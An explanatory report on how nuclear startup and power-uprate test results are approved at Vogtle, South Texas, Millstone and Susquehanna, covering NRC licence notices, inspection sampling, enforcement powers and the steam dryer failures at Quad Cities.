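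The plateau review record is a one-page form. The director has to list tests that the crew did not complete as required, tests whose results nobody has reviewed, and exception reports that are still open. The list is followed by a printed statement that the testing has succeeded apart from the listed items, and that these "can be carried without impacting the safe operation of the plant." The director signs a recommendation, somebody notes the meetings at which the board and the committee considered it, and the plant manager signs the approval.

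The form makes an unfinished test hard to forget, because the director has to name it. It records the reviewers' reasoning less well. The favourable conclusion is already printed, and there is no space to explain why an open item is safe to leave open or to record a dissenting opinion. The same printed statement says that all exception reports "have been resolved", just below the space for listing open ones. A board could complete this form without a proper debate, although a careful board could still have one and record it in the exception reports or its minutes.

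To leave the 97.5% plateau, PPL needed the plant manager's approval. It also had to send its steam dryer evaluation to the NRC and wait 96 hours after the agency confirmed receiving it.

### Independence from the schedule

At all four plants, at least one reviewer outside the test crew checks the results before the final decision, but the reviewers differ in how independent they are of the people who want to proceed.

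| Plant | Who reviews startup or uprate results | Who gives final approval | Outside companies with a formal role in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | Startup engineer, then Joint Test Working Group | Plant manager | Westinghouse and the architect-engineer |
| South Texas | Reactor support manager, then plant engineering manager | Plant manager | None named |
| Millstone 3 | Evaluator from outside the testing department, startup supervisor, Joint Test Group, then operations review committee | Unit superintendent | The main design organizations |
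| Susquehanna 2 uprate | Test programme director, test review board, then operations review committee | Plant manager | None named |

Vogtle's plan explicitly barred the people who had designed a system, or who were responsible for its satisfactory performance, from writing or conducting its tests. This helps because an engineer who has spent years on a cooling system may be too ready to blame a bad reading on the instrument. The designers can still contribute through the working group, where people from other organizations can question them.

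The rule did not separate testing from scheduling. According to the NRC review, the manager in charge of startup prepared the detailed test schedule, supervised the startup engineers and took part in the Joint Test Working Group. A startup engineer with a bad result therefore worked for the person whose schedule it would disrupt. The group also oversaw the planning and scheduling of tests and reviewed their results. This arrangement makes the people who decide whether a result is acceptable responsible for the delay if they reject it. There are practical reasons to combine these jobs, however, since a failed test changes what the crew can do next.

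The plant manager faces the same conflict on a larger scale. A new reactor held at 50% power sells less electricity than its owners planned, and contractors may be waiting to finish their work. At South Texas, the plant manager approved each power increase and also had to reconcile the test schedule with operator training and staff workloads. A manager in this position could go too fast without falsifying anything, by accepting a weak justification, carrying an exception to the next plateau or agreeing that a test is unnecessary. Each of those decisions might look defensible on its own.

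There is still a good case for leaving the decision with the people who run the plant. They saw how it behaved during the test and know which valves have been sticking and which instruments have needed repeated adjustment. An outside reviewer would often have to learn this from documents those same people wrote. The NRC also expects the test programme to familiarize the operating staff with the plant and to try out its procedures, and evaluating surprising results is part of how staff learn the plant.

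The plant manager also has a reason to be careful, because the operating company keeps the plant after the vendor and builders leave. A pump that performs badly at 50% power may force a shutdown at 100%, and the manager will have to deal with it. This incentive is strongest for faults that soon interrupt production. It is weaker for a fault in a standby safety system, which might cause no trouble for years until the system fails in an accident. The case for a reviewer who isn't responsible for the schedule is therefore stronger for standby safety equipment.

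Companies can give staff below the plant manager some power to resist the manager's decisions. At South Texas, shift managers could refuse or stop a test if it might endanger people or equipment or violate the plant's operating limits. This power protects against immediate danger, but it gives less protection against a poor decision to accept earlier test results, because the plant may appear normal when operators start to raise power.

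It is hard to establish how often test review boards refuse approval. The documents from these four plants describe procedures, and none records a case in which a board refused to let power rise or approved a result that later proved unsafe. The most useful evidence would be in exception reports and meeting minutes. South Texas kept its completed test packages at the plant, and Millstone's operations review committee recorded its acceptance of results in its minutes. Even a complete set of minutes could understate a board's influence, because a director who expects a refusal can fix the problem before calling the meeting.

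Southern Nuclear's slowness to correct cabling problems at Vogtle 3 is some related evidence about companies' ability to find their own faults. These were construction faults, not startup results that the Joint Test Working Group had wrongly passed. But the review of startup results also depends on staff reporting problems, since a board can only consider exceptions that someone has recorded, and on the corrective action programme dealing with those problems.

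Susquehanna is a more favourable example. According to Rausch's procedure, an inspection inside the Unit 1 reactor found a problem that limited its core flow to less than the normal maximum until workers could correct it. PPL wrote the Unit 2 test procedure so that the crew could apply a lower flow limit there if a similar inspection found the same problem. Again, this was an inspection finding and not a board's refusal, but the procedure shows a company planning for a result that would restrict its own plant while it was trying to get more power out of it.

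## Notifying the regulator before raising power

Even after a company has approved its own test results, it may have to tell the regulator before it raises power. At the two new Vogtle units, Southern Nuclear had to write to the NRC at the end of each phase of startup testing. Once it had sent the letter, its licence allowed it to begin the next phase without waiting for an answer.

The NRC's *Combined License Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit 3*, which took effect in February 2012, contains the original wording of these notification conditions. Unit 4's licence had matching conditions. The NRC has since removed them from both licences by amendment. The updated pages that Turner (2025) sent to Southern Nuclear in *Issuance of Amendment Nos. 208 and 206* keep only the full-power limit of 3,400 megawatts of heat.

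### Four notices

Conditions 2.D.(2) to 2.D.(5) of the 2012 licence each cover one phase of testing. In each phase, Southern Nuclear had to run the listed tests, review the results, confirm they were acceptable and notify the director of the NRC's reactor office in writing. After each notice, the company could do something the licence had not yet allowed.

| Condition | Tests to complete before the notice | What the company could do after sending it |
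|---|---|---|
| 2.D.(2) | Five special preoperational tests of the new reactor design | Load fuel and run pre-critical tests, provided the NRC had also made its finding on the ITAAC |
| 2.D.(3) | Pre-critical tests | Start a chain reaction and operate at up to 5% power |
| 2.D.(4) | Initial criticality and low-power tests, including two special tests of cooling | Operate at up to 100% power, but only for power ascension testing |
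| 2.D.(5) | Power ascension tests, including special tests of a misaligned control rod and of changing output to follow demand | Operate normally at up to 100% power, under condition 2.D.(6) |

Fuel loading was the only step that needed a decision by the NRC as well as a notice. Condition 2.D.(2) also required Southern Nuclear to report that it had completed all the ITAAC, but the company could not load fuel until the NRC made its finding. At the three later steps, the company's letter was enough.

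In the first notice, Southern Nuclear certified only five tests that the licence required because the design was new, not the whole preoperational test programme. In one test, the crew heated the large water tank inside the containment building. In another, it measured vibration in the structures inside the reactor vessel. Southern Nuclear could therefore send this notice long before the plant was finished.

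Southern Nuclear had a nearly identical duty to confirm the results in all four phases. It could confirm that the results were "within the range of acceptable values predicted," or otherwise confirm that the systems performed their functions. For example, the crew might turn off the coolant pumps to test natural circulation, in which heat alone keeps the water moving, and find that the water moved more slowly than predicted. If engineers showed that the flow was still enough to cool the reactor, the company could count the test as a success. But the licence did not require the company to mention the discrepancy in its notice.

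The words "only for testing" in condition 2.D.(5) restricted why the reactor could run, but the plant could still deliver electricity during the tests. MEAG Power (2023), one of Vogtle's owners, reported that Unit 3 first supplied the grid on 1 April, almost four months before Southern Nuclear sent the final notice.

Southern Nuclear could declare by letter that it had finished a phase, but it needed the NRC's agreement to relax an operating limit. On 31 January 2023, shortly before Unit 3's first chain reaction, the company applied for exceptions to the plant's operating limits for the same water tank inside containment. It could not use them until the NRC approved them in its *Issuance of Amendment*.

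### What happened when a letter arrived

Billy Gleaves, a senior project manager at the NRC who handled several of these notices, included the agency's communication plan for the last three in an email, *SNC Notification Received of Vogtle Unit 4* (Gleaves, 2024). Under the plan, the unit has authority to go to the next level once Southern Nuclear submits each notice. The plan also contains draft emails telling NRC staff about each notice. The draft for the pre-critical notice, which allows the first chain reaction, includes the sentence "No specific response to the subject SNC letter is required." The NRC would only email the company to acknowledge receipt.

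The plan was mainly for telling people that a notice had arrived. Project staff would tell senior managers, lawyers and the resident inspectors the same day. The plan listed no outside stakeholders and no press release, although the regional press officer might post a photograph of the resident inspectors in the control room when the reactor went critical. The finance staff needed to know about the last notice because it started the annual fees that operating reactors pay. The plan included no task to review the test results before the notice took effect.

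Southern Nuclear sent Unit 4's last notice on the evening of Friday, 26 April 2024. On Sunday morning, Gleaves emailed colleagues that the unit had gained its authority to operate at full power "upon this notification," which meant it had already held that authority for more than a day.

The letter is very short. In *Completion of Power Ascension Tests*, Leighty identified the licence and the condition, explained that an NRC office had merged with another, and stated in one sentence that Southern Nuclear had successfully completed the tests. The rest is a contact number, a list of people receiving copies and a statement that the letter makes no regulatory commitments. The letter gives no measurements, test dates or list of results that missed their criteria. Leighty invited questions about "the enclosed information," but the letter lists no enclosures.

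*Completion of Power Ascension Tests* (Coleman, 2023), the letter sent for Unit 3 the previous summer, was no more detailed. Its wording is almost identical to the later letter's, apart from the unit, dates and signature. The two reactors had gone through months of different tests and faults, but the letters do not show those differences. The ITAAC closure notices had to contain much more information.

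### The dates at both units

The communication plan gives dates for the notices, but some are estimates and at least one is a misprint. Letters and emails from the time show the actual dates in most cases.

| Notice or decision | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Special preoperational tests complete | 17 February 2020 | 17 February 2020 |
| All ITAAC complete | 29 July 2022 | 20 July 2023 |
| NRC finding that the plant meets the ITAAC | 3 August 2022 | 28 July 2023 |
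| Pre-critical tests complete | 2 March 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
| Initial criticality and low-power tests complete | 7 March 2023 | About 15 February 2024 (NRC estimate) |
| Power ascension tests complete | 28 July 2023 | 26 April 2024 |

*Completion of Initial Criticality and Low-Power Tests* (Gleaves, 2023) reproduces the emails confirming that Southern Nuclear sent Unit 3's low-power notice at 3:18 pm on 7 March. The subject line named both the initial criticality tests and the low-power tests. Gleaves acknowledged the notice at 4:51 pm and wrote that no official response was necessary. Georgia Power's *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches initial criticality* (2023) had announced the first chain reaction on 6 March, which left about a day for all the low-power tests.

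The letter's serial number, ND-22-0937, suggests that Southern Nuclear reserved or drafted it in 2022. The serial numbers on the two power ascension letters match the years the company sent them. Preparing a letter early isn't improper, and startup schedules often slip. But if the text was ready before the tests, it can't have depended much on the test results.

The plan dates Unit 3's last notice 29 July 2023, but Coleman's letter is dated 28 July. The plan may give the date NRC staff logged the letter. The difference matters little in practice because Unit 3 did not enter commercial operation until 31 July.

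The plan dates Unit 4's pre-critical notice "2.8.28." This must be an error for 8 February 2024, because the plan marks the notice as complete and forecasts the next one, the low-power notice, for 15 February 2024. The plan's forecasts could be well off. It forecast Unit 4's last notice for 5 March, and the letter came more than seven weeks later. If Southern Nuclear complied with its licence, it must have sent the low-power notice before going above 5% power, and so before 26 April.

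On 28 July 2023, Bowman informed Southern Nuclear that the NRC had made its finding for Unit 4, eight days after the NRC received the company's statement that all the ITAAC were complete. The company needed that finding before it could load fuel. Coleman's letter, also dated 28 July, allowed Unit 3 to operate normally at full power, and the company did not have to wait for the regulator before taking that step.

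### From a 14-day report to a precondition

Southern Nuclear originally proposed a weaker condition on startup testing in June 2010, while the NRC was reviewing its licence application, and revised it that October. The company would review the results of each phase and notify the NRC within 14 days of completing the tests. For the special tests of the new design, it would write to the NRC within 30 days of confirming that the results were acceptable. The proposal did not require the company to send a notice before starting the next phase.

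The NRC staff replied that this had "some of the necessary attributes" and that they planned to impose more. They mainly wanted licence conditions to ensure that designated company managers had reviewed and approved the relevant results before power ascension began. They also wanted adequate and timely notice for the NRC, but they did not propose to approve the results themselves.

The staff's draft condition, listed in the NRC's *Post Combined License Activities*, replaced the 14-day deadline with authorization "upon submission." Southern Nuclear would have to send one notice before low-power testing and another before power ascension. Under the company's proposal, by contrast, it could have sent Unit 3's low-power notice up to two weeks after the tests, when the reactor might already have been running well above 5%.

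The draft still had gaps. It combined the pre-critical tests and initial criticality in one phase, so the first startup notice would have come after the reactor had sustained a chain reaction. The last notice, at the end of power ascension, would not have released any further step. The company had to report the special preoperational tests, but the draft did not make fuel loading depend on that report.

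The issued licence closed all three gaps. Southern Nuclear had to report the special tests before loading fuel and the pre-critical tests before starting a chain reaction. After the low-power notice, it could go to 100% power, but only for testing, and it had to give the final notice before normal operation. The licence also changed the trigger for each startup notice from "completion" to "successful completion," which made it harder for a company to argue that a failed test met the condition.

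### Other reporting duties

Southern Nuclear had to report any violation of conditions 2.D.(3) to 2.D.(6) to the NRC's operations centre within 24 hours and follow up in writing. This requirement would have applied, for example, if operators had taken Unit 3 to 7% power before the company sent the low-power notice. The 24-hour deadline did not apply to condition 2.D.(2), which covered the review of the special preoperational tests. It would still have applied if the company had loaded fuel without sending the notice for those tests, because 2.D.(3) prohibited it.

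The 24-hour rule works best for violations that are easy to recognize, such as exceeding a power limit. It is less useful when the company has misjudged a result, because managers who believe a test succeeded will not know they have anything to report.

The licence gave Southern Nuclear 30 days to report changes to the test programme. At Unit 3, the low-power notice came only five days after the pre-critical notice. The company could therefore have changed a low-power test, run it and moved on to power ascension more than three weeks before it had to report the change.

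When NRC staff reviewed the earlier Bellefonte application, which contained the same proposal, they recorded unresolved concerns about its controls on changes to the test programme. In the Vogtle review, they reconsidered the proposal and found it adequate and consistent with existing rules. They therefore accepted the company's offer on changed tests, though they tightened its offer on completed ones.

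Southern Nuclear's fullest account came last, in a startup report that had to describe each test, compare the measured values with the design values and explain any corrective action. If one report did not cover initial criticality, the end of testing and the start of commercial operation, the company had to send supplements every three months until it had covered all three. Based on Unit 3's dates, the reporting deadlines in the company's plan fell between late October and early December 2023, about three to four months after the plant entered commercial operation.

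### How much a notice achieves

The notice requirement makes the company finish its review before it raises power, which is an improvement on the 14-day proposal. A manager under schedule pressure can't start the next phase and leave the previous phase's results for later without breaking the licence or signing off an incomplete review.

The letter also records the company's judgement under a named person's signature, but the signer did not make that judgement. Coleman and Leighty worked in regulatory affairs, while under Vogtle's plan for reviewing results, the plant manager had final approval. Someone investigating a bad decision would need the internal records to find out who made it and why.

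Permission begins when the company submits the notice, so an inspector can check compliance by comparing the email's time stamp with the reactor's power history. Going above 5% power at 3 pm on 7 March would have broken the licence, but by 4 pm the company had permission, even though Gleaves had not yet acknowledged the email.

A false notice would expose the company to enforcement, since the licence required it to have completed the tests successfully. This should discourage a company from inventing results or skipping a test, but it is a weaker deterrent against interpreting results too optimistically. The licence allowed Southern Nuclear to accept a result outside the predicted range if it could otherwise confirm that the system worked. To challenge that decision, the NRC would have to show that the company's reasoning was bad, and the letter did not contain any reasoning.

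The notice gives the NRC little time to object before power rises. The licence set no waiting period, so Southern Nuclear could have started its chain reaction, and later gone above 5% power, within minutes of sending an email. The NRC could still have ordered the plant to stop. PPL's 96-hour wait at Susquehanna shows that a waiting period is possible.

The longest gap between notices was during power ascension. After its notice of 7 March, Southern Nuclear did not have to send another until it had finished testing at full power, 143 days later. Davis (2023) recorded in *Initial Test Program and Operational Programs Integrated Inspection Report* that between April and June the company tested Unit 3 at 25, 50 and 75% power, cut off outside electricity at two of those levels and tripped the plant from 100%. These steps involved far more heat and radioactive material than the low-power tests,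 but none required its own notice. The NRC gave the company permission to go all the way to full power on the basis of a letter about a reactor that had run at no more than 5%.

The company could have made its notice much more informative by attaching a list of results outside their predicted range and of problems it was carrying into the next phase. PPL's managers already had a one-page form for this at Susquehanna. The extra work would have been small, because the company needed the same information for its own review. The list would not have given the NRC a veto, but staff could have used it to decide what to examine.

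Without such a list, a timely objection depended on people who already knew how the tests had gone. Southern Nuclear sent its 7 March email to more than 20 NRC employees, including Brian Kemker and Jason Eargle. Davis lists both as senior resident inspectors, with Eargle responsible for testing. They could compare the company's statement with what inspectors had seen at the plant.

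## Checking the company's decision: NRC inspectors

The company approves its own startup results, but NRC inspectors check a sample of its work. They read test procedures, watch some of the tests and examine the results. The company does not need an inspector's signature to raise power, but inspectors can report what they see to senior NRC officials, who can stop the plant.

The NRC startup guide summarizes the chapters of the agency's inspection manual that cover this work. Under Chapter 2504, inspectors look at preoperational testing and at company programmes that support construction but are not directly related to the ITAAC. Under Chapter 2514, which applies from fuel loading to the end of power ascension, they verify that the company is meeting the requirements and conditions of its licence.

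Resident inspectors do much of this work, with help from specialists. The NRC's *List of Construction Inspection Reports* says that the number of residents at a construction site depends on the expected workload, and that regional offices and headquarters send more people as needed.

### Four tests from start to finish

The NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections* (Inspection Procedure 72304, 2019) gives detailed instructions for the AP1000, the Westinghouse design at Vogtle. Inspectors must choose at least four startup tests for each reactor from the first of three lists. They should get approval from regional managers before choosing a test from the other two lists. The NRC allows about 80 hours of direct inspection per test and 320 to 480 hours per reactor, enough for four to six tests.

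The inspectors follow the same tests through three stages. They begin with the written procedure, which the company provides about 60 days ahead. They check that operations managers have reviewed it, that the acceptance criteria are clear, and that the critical limits come from an identified source such as the plant's safety report. They can therefore spot a loosened limit before anyone has a result to defend. They also check practical details, such as whether the procedure includes removing any temporary wiring afterwards.

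An inspector must finish that review before watching the test. During the test, the inspector checks that the crew is using the current version of the procedure, has enough operators and has calibrated its instruments. The inspector should also know what main readings to expect. In one of the NRC's examples, a flow falls to a tenth of its starting value for some seconds and then recovers within two minutes. The instructions also warn that readings can each be within expectations but together point to something unexpected.

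Inspectors have to find out the test dates early enough to attend, because their instructions forbid them to ask the company to delay a test until they arrive.

The last stage starts after the company has evaluated and accepted the results. Inspectors do their own technical analysis to check the company's, and review every test change and deficiency. If a result did not match the prediction, the company may have changed the design, asked the manufacturer to evaluate the difference or restricted how the plant operates. The inspectors check that the company carried out its response properly, including any retest. But the company does not have to wait for this review before raising power, so inspectors may find a mistake in the results from 50% power when the reactor is already at 75%.

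### What an inspector can do at a hold point

Suppose the plant manager at Vogtle is about to release the hold at 50% power. Federal rules give resident inspectors the same kind of access to the plant as regular employees, and forbid the company from warning staff that an inspector is coming. An inspector can therefore stand in the control room, read the open exception reports, question the engineers and tell the plant manager if an explanation looks weak.

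The inspector can't release the hold, approve a result or excuse the company from a test, and can't tell operators how to run the reactor or order them to stop. If the inspector objects, the plant manager can still go ahead unless that would violate the licence or an NRC rule. Even then, the inspector has to rely on the company to hold back or on someone more senior at the NRC to intervene.

Inspectors can get a company to correct a test just by asking about it. NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant (VEGP), Unit 4* (2023) describes a test on 20 March 2023, before the unit had fuel. A crew was measuring the positions of pipes and equipment while the plant was cold, to see later how far they moved as it heated up. Inspectors noticed that some of the measuring devices were past their calibration dates or had no calibration records, and that the crew had not entered them in the equipment log.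 After the inspectors asked about this, the company stopped the test, removed the devices and repeated the measurements with calibrated ones.

Someone at the company had already certified that the test's prerequisites were met. The inspectors concluded that staff should have questioned the calibration first. The mistake was easy to correct because the crew only had to measure again. A plant manager might resist more if the inspector's question meant holding a finished reactor at half power for a week.

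### Stopping a startup

If the company does not respond to an inspector's questions, the inspector first raises the matter with supervisors in the regional office, who can call the company's executives the same day. The NRC can then take formal action.

| Means | Who can use it | Does it bind the company? | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and objections | Any inspector, then managers in the regional office | No | Minutes or hours, if the company agrees |
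| Confirmatory action letter | Usually the head of the regional office or a director at headquarters | Not by itself, but the NRC can follow it with an order | Hours or days, once the company agrees |
| Order | The Commission, or senior officials acting for it | Yes | At once if the NRC makes it immediately effective, otherwise after the company has had time to ask for a hearing |
| Suspension of the licence | The Commission, or senior officials acting for it, through an order | Yes | The same as for other orders |

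A confirmatory action letter records what the company has agreed to do about a significant safety concern. It might say that the reactor will stay at 50% power until engineers have explained a vibration and the NRC has reviewed their explanation. This creates a hold point that the licence did not contain. The company agrees voluntarily, but it knows that the NRC may issue an order if it refuses.

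Under Section 2.202 of its regulations, the NRC can issue an order that changes, suspends or revokes a licence. The company can normally answer and request a hearing before the order takes effect. The NRC can make the order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. The company can still challenge the order, but it has to comply in the meantime unless the order's immediate effect is set aside.

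Even with these powers, the NRC may take weeks to act formally. In September 1981 it issued a low-power licence for Diablo Canyon. Late that month, the owner discovered that engineers had used the wrong diagrams in part of the earthquake analysis, and postponed fuel loading on its own initiative. The NRC suspended the licence about seven weeks later, in November. The delay did little harm because no fuel was in the reactor, but seven weeks would be a long time during power ascension.

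The NRC's usual method of grading inspection findings is slower still. Inspectors rate each finding Green, White, Yellow or Red, in order of increasing significance. The NRC began a special inspection of faulty cable work at Vogtle 3 in June 2021 and sent the company the final ratings on 17 November (NRC, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*, 2021). The same unit later went from its pre-critical notice to its last startup notice in less than five months. At the pace of the cable case, the NRC would have rated a serious fault in low-power testing at about the time the plant entered normal operation. A rating is therefore a poor way to stop a startup, although managers can act on a finding before settling its colour.

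Using the stronger powers also requires a decision by someone who was probably not at the test. An official in Washington who is considering an immediate order needs to know what happened, why the company's explanation is wrong and how urgent the danger is. Vogtle's one-sentence notices included none of this, but inspectors can provide it for the tests they have followed.

### Results at Vogtle 3 and 4

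Most of the NRC's published inspection hours for Vogtle concern construction. NRC resource figures for 3 August 2022 list roughly 34,000 direct inspection hours at Unit 3. The company received permission to load fuel that day, so the total includes no time spent watching the fuelled reactor start up. The 320 to 480 hours planned for startup tests equal about 1% of that total. Resident inspectors also spend time at the plant on other inspections, but the difference shows how much of its checking the NRC does before fuel loading.

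Individual inspection reports often mix construction and startup work. Three from 2023 illustrate the difference:

| Unit and period | Stage of the plant | What inspectors checked in the test programme | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 4, January to March | Before fuel loading | Preoperational tests, including hot testing | One Green finding, for the uncalibrated devices |
| Unit 3, April to June | Power ascension | Two tests as they happened, the results of two tests, and the positions of the fuel | None |
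| Unit 4, July to September | End of construction and fuel loading | Preoperational tests, preparations for loading, loading procedures and the positions of the fuel | None |

The Green finding relates to construction. It was a "non-cited" violation, meaning the NRC issued no formal notice because the company had recorded the problem for correction, the effects were minor, and the violation was neither repeated nor deliberate.

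NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant (VEGP), Unit 3* (2023), the report Davis signed for April to June, covers startup. Inspectors watched the crew use a workstation outside the main control room to shut the reactor down and keep it stable for at least 30 minutes, and they reviewed the results of that test. They also watched the test in which the crew tripped the main generator at full power.

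The other set of results came from a test of the system that cuts reactor power quickly when the plant loses its electrical load. The documents the inspectors examined included three amended versions of the test procedure and seven entries from the company's corrective action programme, so the test evidently did not go entirely to plan. The inspectors still had no findings, which suggests they were satisfied with how the company had handled the changes and problems.

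The inspections listed in the report don't include either of that quarter's two tests without outside electricity. Resident inspectors may have watched them informally, and the NRC may have covered them in another report, but a reader can't assume that "no findings" covers everything the company did that quarter.

More surprisingly, the inspectors' review of whether every fuel assembly was in its assigned place in Unit 3's core appears in the report for April to June 2023, after the first chain reaction on 6 March. The map of the core is dated 4 October 2022. The company had made its own check, and low-power tests can reveal a misplaced assembly. But the inspectors' review, at least as the NRC reported it, would have come too late to prevent a startup with a misloaded core.

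At Unit 4, the review appears in the same quarter as fuel loading. NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 4* (2023) records that inspectors also watched the company confirm it was ready to load fuel. The report lists this work under Chapter 2504, so anyone counting startup inspections under Chapter 2514 alone would miss it.

The public learned about these inspections later. Inspectors discussed the Unit 3 results with company executives on 11 July 2023, more than two weeks before the company sent its last startup notice. The NRC issued the report on 4 August, four days after the plant entered commercial operation.

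The NRC also issued a notice of violation to Unit 3 in June 2023, after an inquiry by its Office of Investigations. The case number dates from 2021, before the unit had fuel, so this was not a startup violation despite the date of the notice.

### How much a sample can catch

Inspectors who check a small sample of tests are more likely to catch a company that often misjudges results than one that has made an isolated mistake. Suppose a startup programme has 23 tests, which is the number of subjects for which the AP1000 procedure provides specific inspection guidance. Suppose also that inspectors choose four at random. If the company has misjudged one result, the chance that the inspectors choose that test is 4 in 23, or about 17%. Choosing six tests raises it to 26%. If the company has misjudged three results, a sample of four has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. If it has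 misjudged 12, the chance is 96%.

These figures assume that an inspector recognizes every mistake in the tests chosen, which is too optimistic. They also leave out inspectors' ability to concentrate on the tests that matter most, which makes them too pessimistic. But concentrating on those tests makes the inspectors' choice easier to predict. The procedure is public, and an inspector who keeps asking for the date of a particular test has probably chosen it. Staff might then prepare that test with unusual care and be less careful with the others.

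Sampling, like the threat of enforcement over a false notice, deters dishonesty better than it deters wishful thinking. The company can't be sure which records the inspectors will request, and a false entry in one test could lead them to distrust the rest. But an engineer who honestly believes that a high vibration reading came from a faulty sensor has nothing to hide, and an inspector with about 80 hours for the whole test may find the explanation convincing too.

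Inspectors can also miss problems that involve several tests. A slow valve, a slightly low flow and a drifting instrument might each be acceptable, yet together leave the plant with little margin. The test review board is supposed to consider all the results before power rises. Inspectors who follow four tests are less likely than the board to notice such combinations, although the NRC advises them to look for them.

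Resident inspectors partly make up for this because their daily work at the plant covers much more than the chosen tests. The NRC sets aside separate hours to follow up on employees' allegations and other problems. By August 2022, it had used 701 of the estimated 5,000 hours for Unit 3. The low figure could mean that there was little to investigate, or that people did not report what they knew.

### Closeness to the plant

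A resident inspector who works beside the same managers for years may come to trust them too readily. Much of this trust may be earned, because the inspector has seen which managers admit mistakes. But it can also lead the inspector to accept a familiar manager's explanation when an inspector new to the plant would ask for the calculation. The inspector may also hesitate to delay people who are effectively colleagues when hundreds of people are waiting to continue.

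Besides the seven-year limit and the discouragement of socializing, the NRC uses inspectors from elsewhere as a safeguard. The seven-member Unit 4 team for July to September included a reactor inspector and a radiation specialist from another division. Davis, a branch chief in the regional division that oversaw construction, approved the report.

The inspection team was also fairly stable. Eargle and another inspector, Egli, appear in all three of the 2023 reports, and Davis approved each one. This helped because people who had followed Unit 3 knew what to look for at Unit 4. But visiting specialists mostly examine their own subjects, so they may not challenge a resident's general opinion that the company is reliable. The seven-year rotation limit is also longer than any normal plant takes to go from fuel loading to full power, so rotation can limit how long a close relationship lasts but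 won't necessarily bring in anyone new during a startup.

Rotation also does not reduce pressure on the agency as a whole. Nist and Lopez-Santiago report that the NRC based its number of residents at Vogtle partly on the company's published schedule, so that a shortage of inspectors would not delay construction. The company paid the full cost of each resident, and its bills for indirect work such as training went up when construction slowed. It is reasonable for a regulator to avoid delays caused by its own staffing, but an agency that counts avoiding delay among its successes may make inspectors less willing to raise an objection they are unsure of late in a startup, even if they have no personal ties to the plant.

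### Cuts to inspection hours

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its Reactor Oversight Process (the system for inspecting and rating operating plants) to reduce unnecessary burdens and focus on credible risks. The agency announced its 38% cut in baseline inspection hours the following March.

That announcement did not by itself reduce the minimum of four AP1000 tests, because it concerned operating reactors and startup testing has its own inspection programme. It could still affect a new plant. Unit 3 moved into the Reactor Oversight Process in August 2022, when it received permission to load fuel, according to the NRC's 2022 assessment. A future reactor that moves at the same point would have the shorter baseline programme during startup, alongside the inspections of its tests.

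Because the NRC is keeping resident inspectors at each plant, employees could still approach one in person, and an inspector could still walk into the control room. But residents with fewer hours for routine inspections would have less reason to look at equipment and records outside the chosen tests.

The case for cutting inspection hours is weakest in the months of startup, when the company is approving its own first results. Supporters of the cut can argue that many routine inspections find little, and that inspectors should spend their time on the equipment most likely to contribute to an accident. Years of operating records can help inspectors decide what to leave out at an established plant, but a reactor in startup has no such records, and some of its systems may never have run at full power.

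## Requiring federal agreement before power rises

At Vogtle, Southern Nuclear could raise power as soon as it had sent its notice. But a company raising an older reactor well above its original power may have to give the NRC several days to object at each step. A plant that shut down because of serious safety problems may need the NRC's explicit permission to restart. The Department of Energy, which also develops and promotes nuclear power, approves the startup of some new test reactors.

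### Why the steam dryer was hard to predict

The NRC's strictest rules for raising power on a working reactor grew out of problems with the steam dryer, which PPL also monitored during its uprate at Susquehanna. The dryer has no safety function, such as cooling the fuel or shutting down the reactor, but it has to stay intact because fragments can fall into the reactor or travel down the steam pipes.

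The steam dryer came under more strain as companies raised the power of existing plants, because a boiling-water reactor's steam flow rises roughly in proportion to its power. The NRC's *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* (2006) describe three kinds of uprate. The smallest, below 2%, come from measuring power more accurately. Stretch uprates typically go up to 7% without major changes to the plant. Extended uprates have gone as high as 20% and usually need significant changes to equipment.

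Faster steam can also make a loud noise. Short side pipes connect the main steam lines to the relief and safety valves. Steam flowing past the mouth of a side pipe forms eddies, which form more often as the flow speeds up. The steam inside the side pipe has a natural frequency that depends mainly on the pipe's length. If the two frequencies match, the pressure swings grow, much as a bottle sounds when someone blows across its top, and the waves travel back to the dryer. Engineers at Exelon, which owned the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, traced the dryer loads there to this effect in *Quad Cities Unit 2 Main Steam Line Acoustic Source Identification*.

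A resonance like this can appear within a narrow range of steam speeds, so a dryer may be quiet at the old full power but shake hard a few percent above it. Readings from lower power may give little warning.

### Three failures at Quad Cities

Exelon raised the power limit for Quad Cities Unit 2 by 17.8% in March 2002, from 2,511 to 2,957 megawatts of heat. In June a cover plate broke off the steam dryer, and steam swept pieces of the plate down a main steam line. According to the NRC (2004), Exelon recovered the pieces, fitted thicker plates with stronger welds and began watching the plant's steam more closely.

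The dryer failed again the following spring. The NRC (2003) reported that operators noticed extra moisture in the steam on 6 May. They reduced power later that month and shut the reactor down in June. Inspectors found broken internal braces in the dryer and cracks about 90 inches long that went right through the metal.

Unit 1 showed similar symptoms in October 2003. When Exelon opened the reactor in November, a piece of the dryer about 6.5 by 9 inches was missing. A long search failed to find it, but marks on a pump suggested it had passed through and ended up at the bottom of the reactor vessel. Exelon judged that the plant could run safely with the metal still inside and restarted it on 29 November. Vibration had also damaged a relief valve on a steam line, which is more worrying than a broken dryer because relief valves protect the reactor from excess pressure.

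The Union of Concerned Scientists (2004), an advocacy group critical of the uprates, quoted Exelon as attributing one failure to "a lack of industry experience and knowledge of flow-induced vibration dryer failures." The group argued that the company was in effect running an experiment.

The NRC's reviewers had not foreseen the problem either. At a May 2004 meeting of the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, John Sieber recalled that the committee had supported the Quad Cities uprate about two years earlier. Its members had worried about the higher flow mostly because of corrosion. The agency also acknowledged that it and the companies had paid less attention to parts without a safety function when they prepared for higher power. A regulator's sign-off at each power level would therefore have added little in 2002 unless somebody had also measured the vibration.

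### The conditions at Vermont Yankee

The next large uprate came with stricter conditions. On 2 March 2006 the NRC let Entergy raise the power limit of its Vermont Yankee reactor by 20%, from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts of heat. The licence amendment (Ennis, 2006, *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station*) set three hold points, at 105, 110 and 115% of the original power.

At each one, Entergy had to:

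1. Hold power for 24 hours, collect data from 32 strain gauges on the main steam pipes and inspect the plant.
2. Evaluate how the dryer was performing and send the evaluation to the NRC's project manager.
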